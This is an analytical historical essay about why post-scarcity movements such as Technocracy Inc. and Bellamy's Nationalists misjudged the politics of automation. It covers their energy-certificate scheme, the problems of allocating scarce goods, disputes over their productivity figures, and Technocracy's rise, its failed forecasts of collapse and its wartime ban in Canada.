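# What past post-scarcity movements got wrong about the politics of automation

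## What did the post-scarcity movements believe about machines and politics?

Post-scarcity is a condition in which machines produce enough to meet everyone's needs with little human work. Most people who use the term expect food, housing and ordinary goods to become cheap or free, while good land, some raw materials and works of art remain limited. Since the 1930s, several movements have argued that industry had reached this point, or soon would, and that only outdated institutions kept people from benefiting. The best known are Technocracy Incorporated, which Howard Scott and the geologist Marion King Hubbert founded in the United States in 1933, and the Venus Project, which the designer Jacque Fresco started in Florida in 1985. Both wanted to replace prices and politicians with technical methods.

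### Producing enough and deciding who gets it

Whether a society can produce enough depends on its energy, materials, machines and knowledge. Who receives what it produces is a separate question that depends on who owns the machines, what claims other people have on the output, and who can change the rules. The same factory, running without workers, could supply a whole town or enrich a single owner.

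Economists measure part of this with the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share, which goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. In a hypothetical economy with an income of 100, workers receive 60 and owners 40. New machines double the income to 200, but employers need fewer people and the total paid to workers drops to 50. The labour share has fallen from 60 to 25 per cent. The workers are poorer, even though the economy produces enough to make everyone better off. Someone with neither a wage nor any property benefits from the machines only through taxation, public services or gifts.

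Bellamy, Scott and Fresco all hoped to escape the problem of who gets what by abolishing wages and profits. Somebody would still have to decide this under their systems, although the decision would take a different form.

### From Bellamy to Fresco

The American writer Edward Bellamy gave the idea its first mass readership with his novel *Looking Backward From 2000 to 1887* (1888). Its hero, Julian West, falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000, and Dr. Leete explains the new order to him. The book had sold no more than ten thousand copies by the end of 1888, but total sales later passed half a million. Admirers started a Nationalist movement, so called because it wanted the nation to own industry, and formed more than 160 local societies.

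West points out that the American product of his own day, divided equally, would have come to three or four hundred dollars a head, hardly more than enough for the bare necessities, and asks where the rest came from. Dr. Leete credits organisation more than machinery. Doing away with armies, public debts, money, separate household cooking and most shopkeeping might add half as much again to the old output. Distribution, for instance, occupies one-eightieth of the workers, where it once took up an eighth of the population. The bigger savings come from ending what Bellamy regarded as the four great wastes of private enterprise: mistaken ventures, competition, periodic crises, and idle capital and labour. Dr. Leete adds that no amount of mechanical invention could have lifted people out of poverty under private enterprise, because each producer gained when his own product was scarce.

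In Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, abundance depends on a great deal of human work. Every citizen serves in an "industrial army" from the age of 21 to 45, and anyone who managed to escape it would have no other way to live. In return, each person receives an equal credit every year and draws on it with a card at public storehouses. Nobody can transfer the credit, and any unspent balance normally goes back to the common surplus.

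Politics has almost vanished from this Boston. "We have no parties or politicians," Dr. Leete says in *Looking Backward*, and he explains that officials can no longer turn their power into private profit. In the novel, Congress meets once every five years and can only commend new laws to the next Congress. It has almost nothing to legislate about because nearly all the old laws dealt with private property and with buying and selling, which no longer exist.

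This argument is better than it may look, because many political quarrels are about money and some would ease if nobody could be poor. But Bellamy's own details count against his conclusion. He relies on rank, honour and official power to make people work hard for an equal income, and machines cannot make more of those. A single judge normally settles a worker's complaint against an officer, without appeal. Once the year's needs are covered, the nation puts its remaining labour and materials into improvements, so somebody has to choose between projects such as a railway and a hospital, and there are no parties to argue for either.

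Thorstein Veblen, an economist, turned a similar complaint into a theory of who should run industry. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he described modern industry as a single interlocking mechanical system that engineers understood but financiers controlled. He argued that the financiers kept production below what the machines could do because more output would lower prices. He estimated that engineers, if given a free hand, could raise output to between 300 and 1,200 per cent of its current level. He called this "an open secret" and didn't name anyone who had done the calculation.

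Veblen objected to politics as he did to finance, because he thought statesmen and investors both obstructed the industrial system for somebody's special gain. He was nearly as critical of organised workers. He saw their negotiations with employers as a contest between two vested interests, which could at best reduce interference with production a little. He exempted engineers from this charge because they had no commercial stake. Much of his argument depends on that exemption, which is weak because people without shares in a company can still have careers, pet projects and a wish to stay in charge.

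Veblen proposed replacing the owners with a "soviet", or council, of technicians. A small executive of resource engineers and specialists in transport and distribution, advised by economists, would allocate power, equipment and materials among the main industries. No one with business training could hold a responsible post. The technicians would take over through a general strike and then cancel absentee ownership, by which Veblen meant, roughly, the ownership of industrial property by people who do not work with it. Company securities would become void.

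Yet Veblen opens the chapter of *The Engineers and the Price System* that contains this plan by saying there need be "no fear, and no hope" of its happening. He thought technicians could stop American industry within a few weeks, but to run it afterwards they would need at least the tolerant consent of the population and the active support of trained workers in transport and the primary industries. He saw neither, since the public thought of technicians as cranks who needed a businessman to restrain them, and the unions were occupied with pay. The engineers themselves were "fairly contented subalterns". The book reads better as a list of unmet conditions for revolution than as the prediction of one that many later readers took it for.

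Scott had known Veblen in New York after the First World War, and during the Depression he built a popular movement, Technocracy, on the diagnosis. Its members used the term "price system" for any economy that distributes goods through money and exchange. They held that such a system could not work under abundance, because the more plentiful a good becomes, the less anyone can charge for it. They wanted engineers to run most of North America as a single territory, with energy certificates in place of money. In 1938 the organisation promised that this territory would have no place for politicians or financiers.

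After the Second World War, a new science gave such plans a different vocabulary. In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed that name for the study of control and communication "whether in the machine or in the animal". Later users extended the term to organisations. Cybernetics includes the study of feedback, the return of information about a result to whatever produced it, so that the next action can correct the last. A steam engine's governor does this with spinning weights, which rise as the engine speeds up and close the valve to slow it down. Wiener took "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman, which is also the root of "governor", partly in recognition of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors. Bellamy had already used the governor to describe a planned economy, with supply "geared to demand like an engine to the governor".

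The comparison has limits that matter for planning. A governor holds an engine at a speed somebody else has chosen, and a steersman can keep a ship on course for a harbour he had no say in choosing. Control can also fail at the task it is given. In wartime work on predicting signals, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow found that the apparatus that followed smooth curves best was also the one that small irregularities most easily made oscillate. An economy is full of irregularities, and a planner who reacts sharply to each one may make matters worse.

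Fresco, a former member of Technocracy, drew on both traditions. He named an earlier organisation Sociocyberneering. Through the Venus Project, he promoted a resource-based economy, in which people would hold resources in common and allocate them by technical survey, without money. The film-maker Peter Joseph founded the Zeitgeist Movement in 2008, and it brought the idea to a large online audience.

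### Two state programmes

The Soviet and Chilean projects for planning by computer were state programmes, not movements. Soviet scientists proposed a computer network to a government that already owned nearly all industry. In Chile, Salvador Allende's elected socialist government began Project Cybersyn in 1971 to help manage the firms it was nationalising. Neither project was based on the belief that abundance had arrived or that government would soon be unnecessary.

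Soviet and Chilean officials belong in the comparison because they controlled industries. Technocracy and the Venus Project never did, so nobody can observe how their methods of allocation would have worked. The officials' experience is evidence about the technical half of the programme, and about how ministries, managers and workers behave when someone tries to carry it out.

### The shared argument

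With differences of emphasis, the movements reasoned in four steps:

1. Machines have made abundance possible, or soon will.
2. Money, business or bureaucracy keeps goods artificially scarce, by holding production down or sending it to the wrong places.
3. Allocating goods is a technical problem, which experts can solve by measurement and calculation.
4. Society can therefore dispense with politics.

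The conclusion is a form of antipolitics, the belief that technical decisions can replace parties, elections and bargaining. This goes well beyond respect for experts. An elected government may let engineers run the water supply, but voters can remove that government if the supply fails. Under antipolitics voters lose that power, because they are not supposed to need it. The state programmes only partly fit this argument. Their designers thought better information and calculation would improve planning, but they expected a government to go on setting the aims.

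The opening claim about abundance is a forecast that events can confirm or refute. The claim about artificial scarcity has much truth in it. Firms with market power do restrict output to keep prices up, and in the Depression factories stood idle while people went without the goods those factories could have made. But reopening idle factories raises output only up to their capacity, which may still not be enough for everybody, so the fact that business wastes a great deal does not prove that there is plenty for all.

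Even if the movements' premises were true, it would not follow that technical allocation could end politics. Suppose a planner knows exactly how much steel, electricity and labour a country has. A computer could then work out which combinations of goods the country is able to produce. One combination might give it more housing, and another a shorter working week. The computer could calculate how much housing the country would have to give up for each extra hour of leisure, but not which of the two people ought to prefer. People could accept the same figures and still disagree. A vote, a price or a committee could settle the matter, but each gives some people more say than others, so the choice among them is also political.

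### Four questions to ask of each case

The first question is whether the forecast was right. A scheme for distributing abundance is of little use until the abundance exists, and a movement that sets a date for the collapse of the old order risks its credibility. The second question is how the scheme would allocate goods: what planners would measure, how people would say what they wanted, and what would happen when too many people wanted the same thing.

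Engineers disagree with one another, and so do the people they serve. Appealing to the facts can resolve only factual disputes, so a plan also needs a procedure for settling disagreements and a way to remove people who decide badly.

The last question is how the scheme would gain power and how it would then keep the gains shared. Both depend on bargaining power, the ability to win terms by withholding something the other side needs. Veblen's technicians had it because industry would stop without them. He also thought their council would have to look after the population, because it could not last without the support of the industrial rank and file. That safeguard works only while those workers are necessary. As machines come closer to doing all the work, strikes become a weaker threat, and people must rely more on votes, legal rights or property of their own.

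A scheme's failure alone does not show that its ideas were wrong. The military coup that overthrew Allende in September 1973 also ended Cybersyn, so the project's end does not show whether the system could have managed an economy. Soviet planners in the 1960s had few computers, and those they had were slow. The American economy began to recover in 1933, just as Technocracy was organising. Such circumstances excuse some failures more than others. Cybersyn could not have prevented the coup, but Technocracy expected the price system to collapse and had no plan in case it survived, so its failure was not just bad luck.

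## What did Technocracy want to put in place of money?

Technocracy wanted to replace money with units of energy. Engineers would calculate how much energy North America could spend on consumption, give every adult an equal share, and price each article by the energy used to make it. Scott and his followers thought this would make distribution a matter of measurement.

### The energy survey

The measurements were to come from a survey of the continent's industries. Scott began it with the Technical Alliance, a group he organised in New York in 1919. His *History and Purpose of Technocracy* (Scott, 1965) lists Veblen, the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz, the physicist Richard Tolman and the accountant Stuart Chase among the members of its organising committee. The Alliance also did paid research for trade unions. For the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, it charted more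 than three thousand corporations belonging to the five big meat packers. The group broke up in 1921 with the survey unfinished.

Scott resumed the work at Columbia University in the early 1930s, helped by unemployed draughtsmen. He and his colleagues wanted to chart a century of output, employment and energy use for some 3,000 commodities. They had reached about 200 when the project stopped in January 1933. According to Time's *Technocrats Expelled*, Columbia's president, Nicholas Murray Butler, had written that any serious study of modern production would have to take their data into account, though he did not accept their inferences. Scott's group never published the full results, so most people knew the survey only from a few charts and some startling examples.

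### Why prices were supposed to fail

The fullest account of the scheme is Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), a set of lessons for members' study groups. Technocracy Inc. named no author, but members credit Hubbert with much of it.

The course supports its claim that prices cannot work under abundance with an argument about wages. In the past, output generally rose only when people worked more hours, so wages distributed the product fairly well. By the 1930s, Technocracy Inc. argued, new machines were raising output while cutting hours. Wages would buy a shrinking share of what industry could make, and factories would close for lack of customers.

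The technocrats thought money made this worse because people can save it, which leaves goods unsold, and can trade it, steal it or gamble it away, so it collects in a few hands. Its value also changes with scarcity, so a sum that matches the year's output in January may not buy that output in December. And money keeps circulating after each purchase, whereas the technocrats wanted a claim that was cancelled once used.

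The point about wages is serious, and is an early version of the worry about a falling labour share. The point about prices is weaker, because a firm whose costs fall by half can cut its price by half and still make a profit, and people with enough income can buy the larger output. If wages no longer provide that income, a government could pay people an income that does not depend on work, and leave prices alone. The technocrats knew of such plans and rejected them. In *The Energy Certificate*, an official pamphlet of the movement, Fezer (1938) dismissed "social dividends" and other monetary reforms because he thought they all presupposed scarcity.

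### The technate

The technocrats called their North American territory the technate, and wanted it run by the people who already operated its machinery. Their model was the Bell telephone system, whose 300,000 technical staff were appointed to their jobs and kept the lines open day and night. Technocracy Inc. thought the company could easily do without its directors and shareholders.

Technocracy wanted 50 to 100 "functional sequences" to manage all production, each covering an industry or service such as steel, farming or public health. The public would have no vote in this system. Superiors would appoint people to every post, up to the heads of the sequences. Those heads and a few other directors would form a Continental Control of about 100 people. The Control would choose one of its members as Continental Director, who would serve until retirement. A two-thirds majority of the Control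 could remove him or veto his decisions. A single research organisation would decide when any industry could adopt a new method, and one continental police force would replace all the local ones.

The comparison with Bell only partly holds. An engineer can test which of two circuits carries a call better, but the Continental Control would also have had to set its own task, which Bell's engineers took as given.

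In return, people would work very little. The Spectator reported in *Technocracy* (1933) that the technocrats believed North America could meet all its needs with a week of four four-hour days. Under the timetable in Technocracy Inc.'s *Study Course Synoptic*, a later and altered reprint of the closing lessons, everybody between 25 and 45 would work for four days and then have three off. They would be divided into seven groups with staggered days so that industry never stopped. Technocracy Inc. started from 660 hours of work a year and arrived at 165 working days and an annual holiday of 78 days. A twenty-year career would total 13,200 hours, which somebody on a 40-hour week works in about seven years. However, the technocrats expected a transitional period of reconstruction, with a working day of six or perhaps eight hours.

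### From the energy budget to the certificate

The certificates depended on a two-year budget, a period long enough to cover a full cycle of the continent's farming and industry. The system would work as follows:

1. Engineers measure the energy that the continent converts from coal, water power and other sources, and the Continental Control decides how much it can spend over the next two years.
2. They deduct the energy needed for plant upkeep and new construction, and for services that nobody pays for individually, such as schools, hospitals, local transport and a minimum of housing.
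3. They divide the remainder equally among the adults and issue it as certificates in each person's name.
4. They charge each article at its energy cost, which they find by dividing the energy used in production by the number of articles produced.
5. Each purchase cancels certificates to that amount, and any balance left at the end of the period expires.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the technate has 100 million adults and budgets 500 billion units of energy.

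| Two-year budget | Units |
|---|---|
| Total energy | 500 billion |
| Less upkeep and new construction | 200 billion |
| Less schools, hospitals and other public services | 100 billion |
| Left for personal consumption | 200 billion |
| Share of each adult | 2,000 |

Making 50,000 coats takes one million units of energy, including the energy used to make the cloth, so a coat costs 20 units. A woman who starts with 2,000 units and buys one has 1,980 left. She cannot lend them to her brother or keep them for a third year. If she has spent 1,700 by the end of the second year, the other 300 lapse. If everyone leaves 300 unspent, the continent uses 30 billion fewer units than it allowed for, and the fuel needed to produce them stays in the ground.

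The budget capped total production, and within that cap the technate would decide what to make by tracking what people bought. If coats sold faster than expected, it would make more coats. Purchases are a workable guide for goods that factories can make in almost any quantity, and the charge for those goods need not change.

The technate would also record everything each person consumed. Technocracy Inc. listed this as a requirement of the system, along with a description of the individual. The certificate would show the holder's age group, sex, district and job, and each sale would add the article and its cost. Fezer printed a specimen in which a blowing-engine operator at a blast furnace buys a pair of men's shoes, size 11, at five past nine in the evening, reducing the operator's balance from 13,090 units to 13,067. Fezer mentioned that the system would also let officials check a person's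 movements across the continent by tracing his purchases.

Much of this surveillance was unnecessary even for the scheme's own purposes. The technate needed to know how many pairs of shoes people took, in which sizes and where, to plan the next batch. It needed names and balances to stop people from trading certificates. Neither purpose required a record of who took which shoes.

### Two flats with the same energy cost

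The energy charge causes a problem when people strongly prefer one of two things that take the same energy to make. Suppose the technate builds two blocks of ten flats from the same factory-made parts, one beside a lake and the other a few streets inland. Building, heating and maintaining a flat takes 300 units of energy over two years in either block, so the charge for every flat is 300 units. A hundred households apply for the ten flats by the lake.

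Energy accounts give the technate no way to choose among a hundred households that want the same few flats overlooking a lake. All the households have enough units, and none can gain an advantage by offering more. The technate could run a queue, but that rewards whoever heard about the flats first. It could draw lots or make households take turns, but then somebody who longs for the view has no better chance than somebody who would hardly notice it. Or an official could decide who most needs the view, in which case people will try to please the official.

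The engineers could also raise the charge to 400 units, then 500, until only ten households still wanted a lakeside flat. But the extra 200 units would measure how much people wanted the lake and have nothing to do with energy, so the charge would have become a price. It would be a fairer price than most because everybody would have the same income to spend, but a society could adopt equal incomes without energy charges.

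The technocrats came close to such a price in their plan for shared cars. Technocracy Inc. proposed that a driver who kept a car for 24 hours and drove only 30 miles should pay for 240, the distance an average car would travel in that time. The rule can be defended on energy grounds, since factories must build more cars when some sit idle. In practice, though, drivers would pay for keeping a car that somebody else could have used.

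Production also uses up things other than energy. Technocracy Inc. sensibly ruled out houses made with chromium because steelmakers needed the metal, but its planners could not have learned this from the energy accounts alone. Later planners could give each scarce input a shadow price, the amount by which a plan's best possible result would rise with one more unit of that input.

Human time raises the same difficulty. Fezer left human effort out of the calculation because it made up less than 2 per cent of the energy consumed. An hour with a piano teacher would then cost almost nothing, and far more people would want lessons than teachers had time to teach. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* questions whether anyone could measure the energy used in service businesses, but even a perfect measurement would not fix the shortage of teachers.

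The technocrats excluded value from their system because, according to a statement of theirs reprinted in *The origin of energy accounting* (2007), "Value has no metrical equivalent." In 1964 J. Kaye Faulkner, an economist writing a dissertation on the movement, wrote to Scott that economists' main criticism of the system was its lack of any theory of value or demand, and he raised the question of value again in a second letter. Scott sent two long replies but never answered the criticism.

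### Would abundance have removed the conflict?

The technocrats generally replied that such conflicts arise from scarcity. Technocracy Inc. argued that there is a "fairly definite limit" to what one person can consume, because the day has 24 hours and people sleep through a third of them. If the equal income were above that limit, nobody would run short. Fezer compared the result to air, which nobody trades because there is plenty for all, and thought the same could become true of any other necessity.

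This is a good answer for bread and shoes, because somebody with six pairs has little use for a seventh and the factory can usually make more. But the hundred households in the example want only one flat each, so a limit on how much they can consume does not help. They would still compete for the flats by the lake even if every flat were free. More energy would let the technate build and heat more flats, but it would not make room for all of them on the shore.

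Better organisation would ease some shortages. Technocracy Inc. expected the staggered working week to end overcrowding at beaches and parks, and it might often have done so. Suppose 7,000 people each want to visit a beach once a week. If they have only Sunday off, they all come that day. If their visits are spread evenly across the week, 1,000 come each day, and a beach with room for 1,500 is no longer crowded. A beach with room for 500 would still have to turn away half of each day's visitors.

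Fezer conceded that the energy certificate was not applicable to "any society operating under scarcity conditions", which was a more damaging concession than he seems to have realised. The certificate cannot allocate particular things that are scarce, and nobody needs one if there is enough of everything for people to take what they like, as with air. It therefore suits an economy in which energy is limited and little else is.

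Abundance would not settle the size of the deductions either. In the worked example, moving 50 billion units from construction to consumption would raise each adult's share from 2,000 to 2,500, but might mean giving up a new railway. Fezer described purchases as the public's continual mandate to the administrators, with no need for representatives or referendums. But purchases only show which of the available goods people prefer, and people could not use them to ask for a smaller construction budget. The Continental Control, which the public could not dismiss, would set that budget.

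### The dispute over the productivity figures

The promise of abundance rested on figures for how much each worker could now produce, which critics attacked in early 1933. *Technocracy*, a British socialist critique by Hardcastle (1933), examined two of the best-known examples. The technocrats said that a miller in ancient Athens produced a barrel and a half of flour a day, while one man in a Minneapolis mill produced 30,000 barrels. They also said that one man's yearly output of pig iron had risen from 25 tons to 4,000 in a century. Hardcastle objected that they had left out the labour of building the mills and furnaces, supplying the fuel and transporting the goods. If 99 other people did that work for each man in the mill, output per worker would be 300 barrels a day, a hundredth of the technocrats' figure.

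Hardcastle then turned to the technocrats' less dramatic figures, which showed American factory employment falling by 6 per cent between 1920 and 1929 while production rose by 36 per cent. Output per worker therefore grew by about 45 per cent in nine years, or roughly 4 per cent a year (Hardcastle's figure of nearly 7 per cent is too high). This was fast growth, but far below the thousandfold increases claimed in the technocrats' publicity. He added that if the labour needed in production really had fallen almost to zero, as one of their supporters wrote, nearly everybody would have been out of work. The technocrats themselves put unemployment at no more than 20 per cent.

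Other critics also disputed Technocracy's claims. In The Harvard Crimson's *Technocracy Scored by Mason as Nation's Newest Fad for Depression Struck Americans*, the economist E. S. Mason cited reports that the survey had overstated the growth in steel output per hour of labour by a factor of 20, though he still thought technological unemployment was a real and growing problem. *Soundness Doubted* (1933), an article in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion, used British and American figures to dispute the idea that workers displaced by machines had nowhere to go. In one case, occupations outside manufacturing had absorbed 550,000 displaced workers and another 500,000 people.

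Engineers, whom the scheme would have put in charge, were divided. The American Engineering Council called Technocracy the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated", as Time reported in *Technocracy's Week*. The professors in Ohio State Engineer's *What They Say About Technocracy* (1933) were milder. James Withrow, a chemical engineer, had heard Scott talk for about five minutes and thought every one of his chemical examples was probably wrong, but he did not think this was enough to condemn the ideas.

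Brickmaking was another favourite example. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress* mentions a Chicago machine that made 40,000 bricks an hour, whereas one man had once needed eight hours to make 450. A. S. Watts, who headed ceramic engineering at Ohio State, agreed that machines were displacing unskilled brickworkers but saw little evidence that they would replace skilled ones. He expected plants to need at least as many technically trained staff as before.

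C. A. Norman, a mechanical engineer at the same university, defended the technocrats' underlying complaint that engineers had the resources, machines and labour to produce far more, but the economic system prevented them. He could make that point without the survey in 1933, because about a quarter of American workers had no job.

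## Why did Technocracy lose its following?

Technocracy lost its following twice. The American public took it up in the second half of 1932 and had mostly lost interest by the spring of 1933. A much smaller organised membership then grew until about 1940, while its leaders promised that the price system was about to collapse. The collapse had not come by the end of the war, and the membership shrank afterwards.

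### Seven months of fame

Scott first spoke publicly about the energy survey on 15 June 1932, to the American Statistical Association in New York. In August the *New York Times* described the work at Columbia, where Walter Rautenstrauch, the head of industrial engineering, had given Scott a base. The two men formed a Committee on Technocracy, and by December preachers and radio comedians were talking about Technocracy. A West Coast publisher sold 10,000 copies of a pamphlet in two days and another 40,000 in a fortnight, according to David Adair's *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (1970), a history based partly on a year observing the movement's Vancouver branch. *Time* reported that a Chicago policeman had arrested two men as "Reds" because he heard them arguing about Technocracy.

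Reporters also became curious about Scott himself. In December 1932 Time printed a story he used to tell in Greenwich Village, in which he astonishes a football coach, then takes off his sweater to show the medals he has won playing in England, Turkey and Germany. His engineering record was shaky too. His friend, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, later wrote that he had left school after the ninth grade. His most notable job had been at a wartime nitrates project at Muscle Shoals. According to American Heritage, government investigators accused him of "gross waste, inefficiency, and shoddy workmanship" there. The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0* (2026) adds that he hid his past and was known for losing his temper when people asked about it.

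A party leader might have survived this, because voters can judge a party's programme without checking its leader's credentials. But Technocracy asked the public to hand over power because of its expertise. Few readers could check the survey's charts themselves, so they had to trust the man who presented them.

On 13 January 1933 Scott addressed 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists at the Hotel Pierre in New York, in a speech broadcast across the country. He didn't explain what the technocrats planned to do. "Technocracy has no theory of the assumption of power," he said, and he closed by wishing everybody a happy landing. One journalist described him groping for words and sneering. Scott later claimed that he had left a sickbed to speak, that somebody had drugged him, and that he had never given a public address before, although he had spoken to the statisticians in June.

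The speech hurt Technocracy, but opinion had started to turn before it. Adair reproduces Henry Elsner's count of newspaper articles about the movement. In the three weeks up to 14 January, the New York Times carried 10 articles in favour of Technocracy and 17 against. In the following two weeks it carried 8 in favour and 21 against.

Scott's respectable allies left within days. The American Engineering Council accused the technocrats of unprofessional activity, questionable data and unwarranted conclusions. On 18 January Columbia's president denied that the university had any academic connection with the group. By 24 January Rautenstrauch and three other leading members had resigned. Rautenstrauch wanted engineers to run industry under a government that stayed at least partly democratic, but Scott wanted them to run the government too.

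### Scott and Loeb part ways

The writer Harold Loeb and several journalists and publishers belonged to a Continental Committee on Technocracy, which had started as a group to answer letters from the public. After the break at Columbia they met Scott, and someone asked whether he would run the movement democratically. Scott said nothing. Eleanor Steele, whom he later married, answered that of course he would, but "Howard should always have the power of veto". The committee's members decided to build their own movement because of this answer, according to Charles Bonner, who later told the story.

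Loeb saw no need to replace the American system of government. He thought voters could be persuaded that abundance was in their interest, and that an elected government could then create a department to produce it. Scott preferred to recruit a small group of technicians ready to take over when the economy broke down.

The two factions met in Chicago in June 1933 at a convention meant to revive the movement. Caterers prepared for five hundred at the banquet, according to Time's *Bayonets for Technocrats* (1933). The headline came from a remark the magazine attributed to Scott, that bayonets would "line up those who wilfully refuse to join the movement". Scott denied ever advocating force, but one of the convention's sponsors stayed away from the banquet, and the factions went home as rivals.

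Loeb's committee claimed 250,000 members in May 1933, which Adair considers clearly inflated. In 1934 the committee got federal money to survey what American industry could produce, with Loeb as director on $45 a week. Scott said he was surprised that Roosevelt's people had bought his competitors so cheaply. The committee let its branches make whatever alliances they liked, and many merged into other groups. The rest of the committee broke up in October 1936.

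Those alliances destroyed the committee, but they brought some of its members closer to power than Scott ever came. Most of its members in Washington State joined a reform coalition that became the Washington Commonwealth Federation and took over the local Democratic Party. Communists later took control of the federation, so the technocrats did not keep it for long.

### The streetcar without a platform

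One of Technocracy Inc.'s most widely circulated pictures showed passengers riding on a streetcar's outer platform, where they might fall off. A city could fine people for riding there, and some would still do it, but an engineer would build cars without platforms. The technocrats thought most social problems could be solved by redesign in this way, and that politicians kept relying on laws and fines because they did not know how to do it.

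This is sensible safety advice. However, people may be riding outside because the car is full, and removing the platform would then leave them in the street until somebody pays for more cars. The engineer in the example also already works for a streetcar company that will build what he designs. The technocrats had no such company, and the example did not show how to get one.

In March 1935 Scott told members that Technocracy was not a political party and would act only when it was strong enough to act everywhere at once. Any political action it took would have to be "the last political action", because it would abolish politics. Until then, members who involved the organisation in a local campaign faced immediate expulsion.

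His alternative was to place trained people in key positions in industry and win the support of an intelligent minority. Veblen had said technicians would need something similar, but few technicians joined. In January 1936 the Vancouver branch's magazine conceded that a technocrat was not necessarily an expert. In a crisis, members would persuade the experts to stay at their posts and fill in for them where necessary. Faulkner, the economist who pressed Scott about value in 1964, also told him that he could find no explicit call for force in the movement's literature and no political route to the technate.

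### Movements that organised voters

Other Depression movements sought votes. Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed a federal pension of $200 a month for everyone over 60 who stopped working and spent the money within the month. His supporters formed clubs across the country, and their pressure on Congress probably helped the much more modest Social Security Act pass in 1935. Senator Huey Long of Louisiana wanted to tax away great fortunes and guarantee every family a home and an income. Roosevelt proposed higher taxes on the rich in 1935 partly to counter Long, who was a possible presidential candidate until he was assassinated that September. The novelist Upton Sinclair, who planned to let the unemployed produce for themselves in idle factories and on idle land, won the Democratic nomination for governor of California in 1934. He received nearly 880,000 votes but lost the election.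 Some of his supporters entered the state legislature, and one, Culbert Olson, became governor in 1939. None of the three men got his plan adopted in full, but sitting politicians had to respond to all of them. In Alberta, the Social Credit movement, whose ideas had something in common with Technocracy's, won office outright in 1935.

In September 1933 an investment banker named Eugene Reed and several other admirers of Technocracy in Los Angeles decided that Roosevelt would never adopt it, and founded the Utopian Society of America. They wanted public ownership of industry and money that people could spend but not accumulate. The society met in private houses and took its members through a series of secret rites called cycles. The first cycle cost $3 to enter, and members had to bring in two more people to reach the second.

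Recruitment by chain letter worked extremely well for a while. In July 1934 the society reported 573,000 members, most of them in Los Angeles, and a rally at the Hollywood Bowl had just drawn more than 30,000 people. But the accounts it published in August showed receipts of $96,839, when 573,000 entry fees of $3 would have brought in over $1.7 million. Monthly dues made up $3,825 of the receipts, and the rest could cover entry fees for about 31,000 people at most. Either the society had enormously exaggerated its numbers, or most members had joined without paying, or money had gone missing. Many members assumed the last of these, and most of the leaders resigned or lost their posts.

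By January 1935 the society's dues income implied fewer than 20,000 paying members, at ten cents a month each. That year it sent a delegation to Washington to see Roosevelt, but the White House declined the meeting. By the middle of 1936 the society was defunct. Ordinary members had little to do once they had learned the passwords, and almost no say in how the leaders ran the society or spent its money. A Townsend club, by contrast, could tell its members which congressman to write to and how he had voted.

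### Waiting for the collapse

Technocracy Inc. outlasted both Loeb's committee and the Utopian Society, largely because it gave its members a course of study and a date. The course took one evening a week for fifteen to twenty weeks. When the researcher A. W. Jones surveyed attitudes to corporate property in Akron, Ohio, in 1938 and 1939, he scored technocrats from 0 to 32, with higher scores indicating more support for the rights of corporations. Members beginning the course averaged 11.9, about the same as other residents, while those who had finished it averaged 2.9. Adair takes this as proof that the course changed people's minds. It probably did, although beginners who disagreed with the lessons may also have dropped out, which would have lowered the average among those who finished.

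Scott had at first suggested that the price system might collapse as soon as 1940. In early 1935 some members in Vancouver were growing restless, because they were sitting in classes while Loeb's followers across the border campaigned. In May the branch's magazine announced that Scott had brought the date forward to 1937, adding that he "does not guess at things". Adair thinks it may be too cynical to call this a deliberate attempt to quieten the membership. Soon afterwards, the Vancouver office was open day and night.

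In October 1936 the same magazine postponed the predicted collapse to "sometime between now and 1940". *The Last Utopians* (Argyle, 2018) records that Scott, speaking in Winnipeg in October 1939, gave the economy another four years. By 1948 another of the movement's magazines said only that the price system could not last much longer and that no one knew how long.

These predictions were useful to the leaders. If the price system was going to destroy itself, the technocrats did not need to defeat it or explain how a few thousand people would take charge of a continent. The editor George Soule had remarked in the New Republic in December 1932 that an inevitable change is convenient because nobody has to worry about bringing it about.

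Membership seems to have peaked between 1938 and 1940. Technocracy Inc. kept its figures secret, so this estimate relies on the number of branches, magazines and lectures. The movement reported that Scott's 1938 lecture tour brought in more applicants than the branches could handle. A severe recession had begun the year before, which may have made his forecast look better than it was. Technocracy Inc.'s headquarters printed the pamphlet *Technocracy in Plain Terms*, which announced that the next advance in society was "already charted", in March 1939 and again in August.

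When 1940 passed, the technocrats said that the war had rescued the price system. War orders did bring the factories back to full production, but this excuse undermined the original theory, which held that an economy based on money could no longer provide customers for what its machines produced. The American and Canadian governments had become the customers and paid with money, and they could have bought houses and schools the same way in peacetime.

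### Grey suits and a wartime ban

After 1937 the movement also began to look alarming. Scott toured that year in a grey suit and a grey car, which members copied and the leadership later made official. Members saluted, wore a badge called the monad, and held that only a small minority of people were biologically capable of understanding Technocracy. In the socialist critique *A Totalitarian Fantasy*, Temple (1944) wrote that the technocrats' most frequent political theme was an attack on all democratic ideas and methods.

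When Canada entered the war in September 1939, Scott sent the prime minister, Mackenzie King, a telegram opposing conscription for any war outside North America. Less than a year later he was demanding what he called Total Conscription, under which the state would call up everyone between 18 and 65 and take over all industry until six months after the war. His followers presented the plan to a meeting of municipalities in Yorkton, Saskatchewan, in early June 1940.

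On 21 June the Canadian government banned Technocracy Inc., along with the Communist Party, Jehovah's Witnesses and several other organisations. King told the House of Commons that one of Technocracy Inc.'s aims was to overthrow the government by force. Argyle notes that nobody produced evidence of this and that the real reasons for the ban are still unclear. Police seized the branches' records and furniture. In October they arrested Joshua Haldeman, a chiropractor and the grandfather of Elon Musk, who had led the Regina branch. Argyle writes that a court acquitted Haldeman and that he later moved to South Africa.

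The government lifted the ban on 15 October 1943 without explaining why. The ban had permanently closed most of the movement's Canadian magazines. It also damaged Scott's standing, because he told members to accept it and did little to defend them. One former member told Adair that this was when people realised that "something was dead at the top". But the movement survived the ban and had 43 Canadian branches in the years after the war. In 1947 some 600 cars joined a grey convoy to Vancouver, where 5,000 people paid a dollar each to hear Scott speak.

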